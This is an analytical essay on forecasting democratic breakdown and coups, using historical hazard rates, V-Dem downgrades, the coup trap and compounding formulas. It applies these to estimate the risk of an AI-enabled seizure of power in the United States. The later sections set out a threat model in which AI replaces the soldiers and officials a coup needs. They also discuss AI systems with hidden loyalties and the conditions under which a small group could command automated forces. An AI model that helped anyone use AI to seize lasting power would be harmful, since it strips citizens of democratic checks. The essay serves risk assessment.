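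Whether a country is above the income threshold can depend on the units. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, converts Argentina's income of $6,055 into $35,966 in 2025 money, which puts Hungary, at $25,703, well below the threshold. Kaufman treats the original figure as 1975 dollars, but Przeworski's figures are in 1985 international dollars. American prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the threshold is nearer $18,000 and Hungary is above it. The United States is well above both figures.

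The lack of failures among rich, old democracies is good evidence that their hazard is low, but it can't show how low. By the rule of three, ruling out rates above Treisman's 0.0004 would take 7,500 country-years without a breakdown, and ruling out rates above the Lexical Index figure would take 15 million. Estimates this small come from extending a curve beyond the cases it was fitted to. Of the breakdowns in Polity's data, 73% occurred in countries with incomes below $10,000 and less than 20 years of democracy.

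One way to test the extension is to assume that income above $26,000 gives no further protection. America's Polity hazard would then be 1.6 times as high, but still only about 0.0006. Age is harder to cap because the shape of the Weibull curve is missing. A rougher check uses Greece in 1949, whose estimated hazard of 0.0021 was the lowest at which any democracy in Polity's data failed. A forecaster who distrusts the model below that level could use 0.0021 for the United States, which gives 1.0% over five years. Jeffreys' prior, applied to American history alone, happens to give the same result.

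*The American Exceptionalism* (Przeworski 2020) extrapolates much further. It calculates that a country with America's history of peaceful transfers of power between parties would break down once in 1.6 million elections. Its data for 1820 to 2008 include only 18 unbroken runs of elections with more than six such transfers, and none ended in a breakdown. Even if each run had included another 30 elections (an illustrative number), the rule of three would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 180 on the risk per election. The much lower estimate therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

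Przeworski doesn't treat that number as a current forecast. He told Gultasli that democracy in the United States is "truly in danger", and he sees the country as an exception among rich democracies. Treisman told Gultasli, in *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, that "we have to reserve judgment" on whether American democracy will defeat the present challenge or gradually erode. Neither man's statistical model includes what a particular president says or does. Skeptonomics made the same point in 2020 and suggested that plausible assumptions could raise the risk to 5% or 10% under a president who would not commit to accepting an election result, but the post gives no calculation for those figures.

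### The rate to carry forward

For the United States, a reasonable baseline rate of breakdown is 0.1% a year, with a range of 0.04% to 0.4%. The low end is Treisman's estimate from Polity data, and the high end comes from applying Laplace's rule to American history alone. The central figure is a judgement that falls between Treisman's 0.07% estimate from V-Dem data and the 0.14% rate for older democracies when one failure is counted. Davidson's offhand guess, equivalent to 0.067% a year, is also within the range.

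The range excludes the Lexical Index figure because no plausible amount of evidence could support it, and the Freedom House figure because it measures a milder event. Someone who gives a lot of weight to current American politics might reasonably choose a rate above 0.4%. These are all rates of breakdown, and lasting seizures of power would be rarer.

The width of the range matters more once the calculation includes AI. The table below applies the illustrative multiplier of 26 to each rate for five years.

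| Annual baseline rate | Five years, no AI | Five years, multiplier of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 41% |

A forecaster who used only the central rate would report 12%. A forecaster who thought the three rates equally likely would average the last column and report 19%, because the high rate raises the average much more than the low rate lowers it.

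## Testing historical rates against later events

Any error in the baseline rate carries over into the forecast with AI, because the forecaster multiplies that rate to account for AI. Nobody can yet test a rate for AI-enabled seizures of power, but researchers can test the historical rate by fitting a model to data up to some year, using it to forecast the years that followed, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

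### How many democracies failed

Treisman ran this test for 2000 to 2018. He fitted models to data up to 1999 using two predictors, the previous year's income per person and a measure of state capacity (roughly, how well a government can administer its country). He then calculated each democracy's hazard in each later year and added these up to get an expected number of breakdowns.

| Record | Predicted breakdowns | Actual breakdowns |
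|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |

Three of the predicted totals almost exactly match the number of breakdowns that occurred. This supports Treisman's view that a fair number of breakdowns should have been expected once so many poorer countries with weaker states had become democracies. In V-Dem's data, however, more than twice as many democracies failed as the model predicted. If the model were right and breakdowns were independent, the probability of 40 or more would be less than 1 in 50,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

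Treisman could raise the V-Dem prediction to 46 by adding economic growth, the previous democracy score, years of democracy and past breakdowns. The same additions made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many failures. He already knew the outcomes when he made these additions, so the 46 is less impressive than the same prediction made in 1999 would have been.

Even the two-predictor models used information that a forecaster in 1999 would not have had. Treisman used countries' actual income and state capacity after 1999, and he included countries that became democracies only after that year. Anyone forecasting the 2030s has to guess future income, state capacity, and which countries will become democracies.

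One forecast made in advance came from Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council. In 2007, they used population projections to predict where high levels of democracy would appear and disappear between 2010 and 2020. In *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, Cincotta (2021) judges that the forecasts did surprisingly well overall but predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy mostly declined.

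### Which democracies failed

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced V-Dem's own forecasting project, which estimates the risk of an "adverse regime transition" in 169 countries over the next two years. An adverse regime transition is a fall from one year to the next on V-Dem's four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. This includes a liberal democracy becoming an electoral democracy, or an electoral autocracy becoming a closed one. The chance of such a fall is about 4% over any two-year period. The forecasts average three machine-learning models, which use more than 400 variables.

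By V-Dem's ratings, seven electoral democracies became autocracies in 2019 and 2020, and four liberal democracies became electoral ones. Morgan and colleagues' lists of the 20 countries most at risk in each group included three of the seven electoral democracies and three of the four liberal ones. Treisman refitted his much simpler models on data up to 2017, and his equivalent lists included four of the seven electoral democracies and all four liberal ones.

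That is a difference of one country in each group, and Treisman drew up his lists after the failures. The lists were also long relative to the roughly 40 liberal democracies V-Dem counted at the time, so 20 names picked at random would include at least three of the four failures about 30% of the time. Among electoral democracies, both methods missed roughly half the failures.

V-Dem later published forecasts for 2022 and 2023. *V-Forecast* gives accuracy figures from test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, for which the researchers retrained the models each year using only earlier data. It also reports that the share of countries with an adverse transition has ranged from 1.4% to 10%, depending on the year. A forecaster who knew the exact long-run average of 4% could still have been wrong by a factor of two or three in a particular year.

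### The record of coup forecasts

CoupCast, which the nonprofit One Earth Future ran from 2016, estimated every month how likely each national leader was to fall to a coup. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, a news article about the system, CoupCast had only about 600 positive examples to learn from, and in 2021 it predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali.

CoupCast's global forecasts are easier to score. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018) reports that CoupCast gave an 88% chance of at least one coup attempt somewhere in the world in 2018, but none occurred. For 2019 it gave 81%, and that April Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir. The 2018 miss is only weak evidence against the model, since events with an 88% chance should fail to happen about one time in eight.

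Africa provides a harder test. CoupCast gave a 55.5% chance of at least one coup attempt there in 2019, which corresponds to a rate of 0.81 attempts a year. Carrying that rate forward gives about two attempts between August 2020 and November 2022, but there were 11. The comparison exaggerates the error because the period begins with the first coup of the wave. It is also an unfair test of CoupCast, which updated its estimates monthly, but a forecast for the window also has to carry a rate forward for several years.

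Historical rates can also overestimate later risk. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) gave the United States a 2% chance of a coup attempt that year, which ranked it 103rd out of 161 countries. That was well above most rich democracies, partly because America's relatively high infant mortality raised the estimates from some of the models. Predictive Heuristics later reported that attempts occurred in only 1.2% of country-years between 2010 and 2019. The United States, though in the safer half of the list, had thus received a higher probability than the world average for that decade. The models were trained on data for 1960 to 2006, when coups were more common.

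CoupCast's researchers changed how they assessed the United States after the attack on the Capitol, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in Low's *Unrest Prediction* (2022). CoupCast had ranked the country very low for both coups and election violence. The researchers then gave more weight to factors such as a leader who encourages a mob, and less to a long democratic history, and the forecast of American election violence rose. They may well have been right, but the attack can't be used to test the revised model because it prompted the revision. The weight on democratic history matters a great deal because that history provides most of America's protection in Treisman's estimates.

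Jonathan Bellish, who headed One Earth Future, came to doubt that the forecasts were useful for policy. He compared them to learning that a baseball team has a 55% chance of winning rather than 50%. His organisation handed the project over in December 2021. Powell's *CoupCast* dates the last estimates in the original files to August 2021 and mentions a relaunch planned for spring 2025.

### Why good ranking is not enough

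Most of these projects measure their accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Treisman's two-predictor models score between 0.76 and 0.82, V-Dem's forecasts 0.85, and Predictive Heuristics' forecasts of coup attempts 0.81. Political scientists regard these as good scores.

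The measure depends only on the order of the forecasts. If Treisman multiplied every hazard by ten, the United States would go from 0.04% a year to 0.4%, but the score would not change. This doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to know which countries are most at risk, but one who intends to multiply the American figure by 26 needs the figure itself to be accurate.

A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how often a warning comes true. V-Dem's forecasts score 0.45, against 0.04 for a forecast that gives every country the average rate. Predictive Heuristics' forecasts of coup attempts score 0.047, against 0.012, and the group acknowledges that most of its models' warnings are false alarms. This measure is more demanding for rare events, but it too depends only on how the forecasts rank cases by risk.

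Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so the event should happen in about 2% of the country-years with a 2% forecast. A forecaster can check this by sorting the forecasts into bands and comparing the predicted and actual frequency in each. Treisman's totals are a crude version of this check, with a single band for all democracies, and a total can be correct even when the forecasts for the safest countries are far off. Suppose that 30 rich, old democracies contributed 570 country-years to his test. They would add 0.2 to the expected number of breakdowns at a rate of 0.04% a year, and 2.3 at 0.4%. The total would be close to 22 either way, so the test could not detect a tenfold error in the rate for countries like the United States.

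Restricting the test to old democracies helps a little. Over the 1,076 country-years that Skeptonomics counted, an annual rate of 0.04% implies 0.4 breakdowns, 0.1% implies 1.1, and 0.4% implies 4.3. The record contains no breakdowns or one, depending on the dataset. The chance of seeing at most one is 93% at the lowest rate, 71% at the middle rate and 7% at the highest. This is evidence against the 0.4% rate, but it barely distinguishes between the other two. It also isn't an independent test, because the same record helped to set the range.

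Distinguishing an annual breakdown rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 country-years of data, in which the two rates imply 10 and 20 breakdowns. Collecting that much data from 30 countries would take more than 300 years. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* draws on a longer historical record, with more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years, which helps with other questions, but few rich, old democracies existed for most of that time.

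### The American downgrade of 2026

In March 2026, V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy, which requires free and fair elections and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also needs a legislature and courts that effectively check the executive, and a strong rule of law.

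According to V-Dem, America's score on the liberal democracy index fell by 24% in one year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. The largest fall was in the score for legislative constraints on the executive, which dropped by a third to its lowest level in over 100 years.

Treisman had charted the hazard of this event and found it extremely low, though he gave no figure. When he wrote, the richest country to have lost liberal-democracy status was Poland, in 2016, with an income of $25,000 per person. Portugal had held the status longest before losing it, in 2020 after 44 years. The United States had more than twice Poland's income and, by V-Dem's count, had been a liberal democracy for 50 years by 2018.

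The formula that uses only quiet years would have done better. With N = 50, it gives a 6% chance of a downgrade in the seven years from 2019 to 2025 under Jeffreys' prior, and 12% under Laplace's rule. If Treisman's model had put the hazard at an illustrative 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 0.7%. The downgrade would then favour the cruder formula by a factor of about 9 under Jeffreys' prior and about 17 under Laplace's rule. The evidence is weaker than these factors suggest, because nobody would be making the comparison if the downgrade hadn't happened. V-Dem also recalculates all its past scores every year, so the classification could change.

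Some people anticipated American democracy's troubles. The political scientist Drezner quotes a prediction that it would "likely break down" during Donald Trump's second term. The passage defines this as ceasing to meet the standard criteria for liberal democracy and explicitly rules out a classic dictatorship with sham elections. A forecaster who read "break down" in the sense used for the baseline rate would have thought the prediction meant a far worse event. *Democracy’s Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, historically grounded theories would have highlighted the risk. That may be right, but nobody can score such theories unless they produce a probability before the event.

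The downgrade doesn't contradict Treisman's estimate of a 0.07% annual risk that the United States falls below V-Dem's threshold for electoral democracy, because the country is still above it. But the downgrade may mean the estimate is out of date. In Treisman's model, a fall of 0.1 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies the annual risk by 3.6, partly because a country with a lower score is already closer to the threshold. A drop of 0.1 in America's score would raise its risk to about 0.26% a year, and a drop of 0.2 would raise it to 0.9%, well above the top of the range for the baseline rate.

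Nord and colleagues describe the electoral components as stable "for now". However, V-Dem updates the indicators specific to elections only in years with a national election, so those indicators could not have fallen in 2025. Staffan Lindberg, who led the report, called the 2026 midterms a critical test, but the report's scores end in 2025.

Forecasting platforms react faster to new events. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an index built from forecasting questions about American democracy. Its expected level for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%. These percentages combine several questions, so neither is the probability of a breakdown.

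### Whether the raters are too gloomy

V-Dem's scores rest on expert judgement, and some political scientists think these judgements overstate democracy's decline. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that more objective indicators show little change. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, summarises their findings. Incumbents worldwide lose elections about as often as they used to, and those who win don't win by larger margins. Opposition parties can compete about as freely as 10 or 20 years ago, and leaders have not become better at evading term limits.

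Treisman suggests why people might overestimate the danger. Vivid events such as coups come easily to mind, and bad news attracts more attention than good news. People also confuse the share of collapses that followed a warning sign with the share of warning signs that lead to collapse. Many civil wars follow political polarisation, for example, but most polarised countries never have one. He presents these biases as plausible hypotheses, without evidence that they explain the current alarm. In the talk that Stanford describes, he added that V-Dem and Freedom House had downgraded different sets of countries, which he saw as a sign of subjectivity. But the two organisations measure different things, so some disagreement is to be expected.

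Counts of elections and term limits miss damage to the institutions that constrain a leader between elections. In 2025 the American president was not up for election and had not reached a term limit, so Little and Meng's main indicators would have looked much the same whether or not Congress had stopped checking him. Treisman concedes that civil rights and political freedoms may have eroded in ways that are hard to measure.

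This dispute affects how a forecaster should read the gap between 19 predicted and 40 actual breakdowns in V-Dem's data. If the experts were too harsh, the model may have been about right, but if they were accurate, its hazards were too low by a factor of 2.1. Multiplying the central baseline rate by that factor gives 0.21% a year, and with the illustrative multiplier of 26, the five-year risk rises from 12% to 24%. Both baseline rates fall within the range of 0.04% to 0.4%, so the gap is no reason to widen it. The bottom of the range is now harder to defend because it comes from a model fitted before the American downgrade, and using it assumes that wealth and a long democratic history still protect the country as well as they did in 2018.

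## Duration dependence and the coup trap over several years

Most of the five-year figures so far come from a single annual hazard, h, using the formula 1 − (1 − h)^T for T years. The formula is exact if the hazard is the same every year, but not if it changes over time. It is also inexact if h is an average over countries with different risks, because the riskiest countries tend to fall first and leave a safer group behind. For the United States over a few years, both errors are small unless AI raises the hazard a great deal.

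### Hazards that change with age

The Weibull curve that Treisman uses is a simple way to describe duration dependence, the change in a hazard with a regime's age or the time since the last event. For a regime that is t years old, the hazard is λkt^(k−1), where λ sets the overall level and k sets the shape. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1 and stays constant if k equals 1. Adding up the hazard between ages t and t + T gives the cumulative hazard

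H = λ[(t + T)^k − t^k].

The probability that a regime of age t falls within the next T years is 1 − exp(−H), as before.

Suppose that k is 0.5, an illustrative value at which a regime four times as old has half the hazard. A forecaster who takes the hazard at the regime's current age and holds it fixed for five years will overstate H, by an amount that depends on the age:

| Age when the window opens | Overstatement of the five-year H |
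|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% |
| 5 years | 21% |
| 20 years | 6% |
| 235 years | 0.5% |

The error is serious for a new democracy but trivial for the United States, because five more years add only 2% to the age of the American constitution. It stays small even if the hazard falls more steeply with age. Treisman's coefficient for years of democracy, taken on its own, would lower the American hazard by only about 5% after five years.

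### Whether democracies become safer with age

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) looks for a point at which a democracy consolidates, meaning that its risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. Consolidation can't be observed directly, so Svolik uses a model to infer it from which democracies survived and for how long.

*The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), Svolik's summary of the article, places the drop after about two decades. The annual risk of breakdown falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. The lower figure is still slightly above the top of the range for America's baseline rate, which is unsurprising because it also covers poorer and younger democracies.

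If a democracy is 18 years old when the window opens and its annual risk drops exactly at 20, it spends two years at 1 in 33 and three at 1 in 200, which gives a five-year risk of 7.4%. Carrying the first year's hazard forward gives 14.3%, almost twice as much. For a democracy well past 20, the simple formula works, and the five-year risk is 2.5%.

Svolik finds that the risk of a coup drops as a democracy ages, but the risk that an elected leader accumulates too much power does not. Svolik likens coups to a childhood disease that stops being dangerous once a democracy has lived long enough. The data contain 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were incumbent takeovers (which Svolik calls executive takeovers), six happened during civil wars, and two happened during popular uprisings.

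If that is right, the age of American democracy protects it from military coups but not from takeovers by a sitting president. But Treisman finds in Polity's data that years of democracy lower the hazard of both, though they lower the hazard of coups more. Svolik had only 27 takeovers in his data, so he could easily have missed a real but modest decline in the takeover hazard.

This disagreement affects the baseline rate much more than the compounding. The compounding formula, 1 − (1 − h)^T, already holds the hazard of takeover constant as a democracy ages. But Treisman's low American estimate depends on a long democratic history, and a forecaster who agrees with Svolik should doubt that such a history offers much protection against an incumbent. That is a reason to favour the upper part of the range of 0.04% to 0.4%.

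### How one coup leads to another

For coups, the time since the last attempt may matter more than the age of the regime. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, so repeated coups in one country might reflect its poverty rather than a coup trap, in which one coup makes another more likely. Coups might also keep a country poor. Londregan and Poole therefore allowed low income and coups to affect each other in the same analysis. They still found that a coup made further coups more likely but had little effect on later growth.

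*Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005) uses African data on 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further. Counting all three as plots, it estimates that the average country had a 10.4% risk of a new plot each year, and that doubling the time since the last one cut this risk by 62.7%. The average time since the last plot was nearly nine years, so a country that reached about 17 years without a plot would have a risk of about 4% a year.

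If governments are most likely to invent plots just after a coup, the invented plots would make a coup trap appear in the data. But the time since the last event also predicted actual attempts and successful coups, which are much harder to invent.

Collier and Hoeffler explain the trap in terms of legitimacy. Soldiers' loyalty normally prevents coups, but rulers who took power by force cannot easily argue that doing so is illegitimate. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, suggest another explanation, that a recent coup shows plotters they can solve the problem of acting together. Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, describes an "atmosphere of crisis" in which plotters exploit a widespread expectation that the president will fall.

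All three mechanisms work through the beliefs of people whose cooperation a coup needs. If AI replaced most of those people, a failed attempt might do less to encourage the next one. The coup trap is therefore a doubtful guide to what would happen after a failed AI-enabled attempt, even if it describes the past accurately.

### How countries left the trap

In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014) used data on 18 Latin American countries across the 20th century and found that open political competition ends the cycle of coups. A president's risk of overthrow started high after a coup and declined with time where competition was absent, but was much lower on average and roughly level where it was present. They found no effect of income or economic growth, which conflicts with Londregan and Poole's account of poverty as a cause of coups, though a study of one region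 covers a narrower range of incomes.

The date of the last coup is therefore most useful for forecasting in countries without real electoral competition. In competitive countries, it is reasonable to assume that the risk of a coup does not change with time since the last one, at least on the Latin American evidence.

Lehoucq's later book covers the same number of countries and more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, slightly under half of which succeeded. Six countries escaped chronic instability. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated an end to the instability through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, incumbents purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

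A falling coup rate can accompany the kind of entrenchment that concerns a forecaster of AI-enabled seizures of power. In Mexico and Nicaragua, coups became less likely as regimes became entrenched. A failed coup can lead to this outcome by exposing a ruler's enemies and giving the ruler a reason to remove them. The hazard of another coup might then fall while the hazard of a lasting incumbent takeover rises.

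A country's coup history also can't predict its first coup. Lehoucq's statistical models predict 80% of the successful coups. Half of the coups they miss date from the early 20th century, when officers were reviving the coup as a way to replace presidents. The other half grew out of fierce struggles between elected branches of government, which are closer to the kind of conflict the United States might have.

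### Trap or hidden differences

Coups are concentrated in a few countries. Of the 491 attempts in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, 23 were in Bolivia and 20 in Argentina. Each coup may have made the next more likely, or these countries may have had a high risk all along for reasons the data do not measure. Both explanations predict that coups will cluster and that they will be rare in countries that have had long quiet periods.

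Hidden differences between countries can look like duration dependence. Suppose half of all countries have a hazard of 10% a year, the other half have none, and neither hazard ever changes. The average hazard in the first year is 5%. By the tenth year, so many of the risky countries have fallen that they make up only 28% of the survivors, and the average hazard among survivors is 2.8%. By the 21st year it is 1.1%. The average has dropped by 78%, close to the 83% drop that Svolik estimates, even though no country has become safer.

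Compounding the 5% average overstates the risk, but the error takes years to build up:

| Years | Compounding the 5% average | True share of countries that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.6% |

The size of the error follows from expanding the formula. For small hazards, (1 − h)^T is approximately 1 − Th + ½T(T − 1)h². Averaging over countries replaces h² with the average of the squared hazards, which exceeds the square of the average hazard by the variance. Compounding the average therefore overstates the probability by roughly

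½T(T − 1) × the variance of h.

In the example the variance is 0.0025, so the approximate error over three years is 0.75 percentage points, compared with an exact error of 0.71. The approximation is too crude over ten years, but it correctly shows that the error grows much faster than the length of the forecast.

A forecaster's uncertainty about a single country works the same way. If America's baseline rate is equally likely to be 0.04%, 0.1% or 0.4%, the average is 0.18%. Compounding that average for five years, instead of compounding each rate separately and averaging the results, overstates the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The difference matters more when the hazards are large. After the multiplier of 26, compounding the average gives 21%, while averaging the three separate probabilities gives 19%.

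Researchers can partly separate a trap from stable differences between countries by comparing each country with itself. They do this with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline in the statistical model and so control for anything about it that doesn't change. If coups still cluster, stable differences can't be the whole explanation. Collier and Hoeffler say some African countries are coup-prone because they never escape the aftermath of a plot, rather than because of fixed characteristics. However, none of their main regressions includes country fixed effects, so unmeasured differences between countries could account for some of the 62.7%.

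Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions, with either regional or country fixed effects, to see which factors remained associated with coups whichever other variables were included. Most did not, but previous coups did. This makes it harder to dismiss the coup trap as a by-product of one researcher's choice of variables.

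In Treisman's models, past breakdowns significantly raise the hazard in data from Polity and V-Dem, but not in data from Freedom House or the Lexical Index. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* models every country-year as an independent contest, so an earlier coup matters there only if it changes a country's measured characteristics.

*Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) separates democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that have merely survived so far. A 30-year-old democracy could belong to either group, and each quiet year makes it more likely that the country is consolidated. Similarly, the formula based on quiet years alone gives a lower estimate of the hazard after each quiet year. The formula assumes that the true rate is constant, but each quiet year is more evidence that this rate is low. With America's 235 quiet years,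 this decline changes the five-year probability by only about 1% of its value.

For a forecast of one country, the cause of the clustering often makes little difference. After a failed coup, the forecaster should raise the estimate whether the failure made the country more dangerous or only revealed an existing danger. The cause does affect how long the estimate should stay high. The risk from a coup trap fades as years pass without another attempt, but a hidden weakness persists, so the forecaster would need a long record without attempts to conclude that the country never had one.

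### A failed attempt inside the window

A two-state model can show when the coup trap affects a short forecast. The probability of an attempt is *a* in a calm year and rises to *b* in a tense year, meaning the year after a failed attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and a success ends the process. If a tense year passes without an attempt, the country returns to calm.

Let C(n) be the probability of a success within n years for a country that starts calm, and F(n) the same probability for a country that has just had a failed attempt. Then

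C(n) = as + a(1 − s)F(n − 1) + (1 − a)C(n − 1)

F(n) = bs + b(1 − s)F(n − 1) + (1 − b)C(n − 1),

and both are zero when no years remain. The terms on the right cover an attempt that succeeds this year, an attempt that fails and leaves the country tense, and a year with no attempt.

The table gives five-year results for three illustrative countries, assuming that half of all attempts succeed (s = 0.5). Keeping s constant over time has some historical support, because success rates have stayed fairly stable while attempts have become rarer. The middle row applies the multiplier of 26 to America's central baseline rate of 0.1% a year, which gives a 2.6% annual chance of a successful attempt and therefore a 5.2% annual chance of any attempt.

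| Country | Attempts in a calm year | Attempts after a failure | No trap | Trap, starting calm | Trap, starting after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| United States with multiplier of 26 | 5.2% | 52% | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Coup-prone | 10% | 40% | 23% | 26% | 40% |

In the stable country the trap adds only 0.1 percentage points, because it matters only if an attempt fails and another succeeds soon afterwards. That sequence is rare when attempts are rare, and a failure in the last year comes too late to matter. If the raised risk lasted for the rest of the window instead of one year, the five-year probability would still be only 2.7%. In the American example it would rise from 15% to 17%.

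The starting state makes a much larger difference. A stable country that has just had a failed attempt has almost three times the risk of one that starts calm, so the forecaster needs to know whether a recent event counts as an attempt. The Cline Center counts one in the United States in January 2021. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries, associates a coup in the past five years with a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. On that five-year definition, the United States' period of raised risk ended in January 2026.

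Adding ten percentage points to the American rate would have been a mistake even in 2022. It would have raised a baseline of 0.1% about a hundredfold, using an average from data in which over 90% of coups happened in non-democracies. The LSE students also acknowledge that their models completely missed the attack on the Capitol.

A forecaster can also count the trap twice. A historical average includes the tense years after failed attempts as well as the calm ones, so it already contains some of the trap's effect, and adding a trap to this average counts that effect again. The two-state model needs a rate for calm years only, which is lower than the average.

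Once a seizure of power has succeeded, the coup trap cannot affect the probability of a first seizure. If the seizure is lasting, there are also no later contests to forecast. Much of the historical trap came from successful coups whose leaders then fell to other soldiers, and that part of the evidence does not apply if a ruler uses AI to make further coups impossible. Only failed attempts, and successes too brief to count as lasting, can raise the risk of a later lasting seizure. Niger's 2023 coup would have been a brief success if the 2026 mutiny had removed the junta.

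### When simple compounding is enough

A forecaster can use 1 − (1 − h)^T for a window of a few years if the annual hazards add up to less than about 0.1, the democracy is well past its first two decades, and there has been no recent coup attempt. At a cumulative hazard of 0.1, even simply adding the hazards overstates the probability by only about 5% of its value. A forecaster needs to calculate year by year for a young democracy, a country with a recent attempt, or any country whose cumulative hazard is well above 0.1 after the multiplier.

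Even then, the starting hazard usually matters more than how it is compounded. In the American example with a multiplier of 26, adding the coup trap increases the five-year probability from 12% to 15%, while raising the baseline rate from 0.04% to 0.4% increases it from 5% to 41%.

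## Setting when the window opens and how long it lasts

The American example with a multiplier of 26 gives a probability of 12% over a five-year window. A two-year window would give 5%, and a ten-year window 23%. The calculation therefore needs dates for when the higher hazard begins and ends. Forecasters often speak more loosely of "the transition to transformative AI", meaning the period in which AI takes over most of the work that people now do.

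### What would open the window

A forecaster has to choose checkable conditions for deciding when AI can replace the people a seizure of power used to need, because nobody will announce it. Davidson listed some indicators, without thresholds, in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. He would watch how far AI has automated government and military work, how well those systems resist illegal orders, how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals, and how much Congress, the courts and the public know about how companies and the executive use dangerous capabilities.

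The automation of AI research will probably come first. Davidson thinks it may be the most important development to watch, because millions of automated researchers could speed up progress in every other field. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, offer a usable threshold, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A company at that point does not yet control an army or a ministry, so this condition works better as an early warning than as the date the window opens.

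For government work, a forecaster could ask whether an agency would keep functioning if most of its officials refused an order. Davidson points to the pushback against the Trump administration's attempts to fire federal employees, which had some effect because the state still needed people to run it. For military force, his main condition is that AI and robots can fully replace soldiers and commanders. He adds that cruder systems might be enough for a coup backed by a sitting president, who could press the rest of the military not to intervene. The window may therefore open earlier for an incumbent than for others.

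When the window opens also depends on who controls the systems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that AI companies already use some unreleased models, and that access to the best systems could become much narrower. One workable rule is that the window opens in the first year that AI could do most of the work of the army or the civil service and a small group could direct it without outside inspection. It would also open if a group could build its own force with AI.

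Small differences in the wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by decades. In an older survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When the survey asked about all human occupations instead, the date was 2116.

Even when a threshold is written down, people can disagree about when it was met. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than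 what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data, whereas outsiders trying to date the automation of an army would probably have much less information.

### What would close it

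In Davidson's account, the window closes when institutions have installed AI systems that uphold a balance of power. He hopes they will do this before AI progress becomes very fast. An army whose robots refused illegal orders from their first day of service would never meet the opening condition, however many soldiers the robots replaced.

Someone would have to verify that the systems behave this way. Davidson said in July 2025 that no outside organisation was working on certifying that AI systems have no hidden loyalties. Until such certification exists and covers most military and government systems, a forecaster has little reason to assume the window has closed.

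Wide access to advanced AI could also close the window. 80,000 Hours suggests that automated research might stall and let slower companies catch up, or that competition might keep giving consumers better models. Wide access would limit a company that hoped to get far ahead of everyone else, but it would do less to limit a president who already commanded an automated army, because citizens with good AI advisers would still have no comparable force.

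The window also closes if somebody seizes lasting power, but its estimated length should not be shortened to reflect this. The formula 1 − exp(−H) already accounts for the fact that a first seizure can happen only once, so shortening the window would count takeovers twice. The length should be the time until safeguards or wide access would have closed the window if nobody had seized power.

### How long it might last

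Davidson thinks the risk will probably emerge and be resolved within four years. That could happen between two presidential elections, so voters might have no chance to respond. His four-year estimate already allows for a takeover ending the period early. At a hazard of 0.0177 a year, the figure derived earlier from his guesses, this possibility shortens a four-year window by about seven weeks on average, so correcting for it makes little difference.

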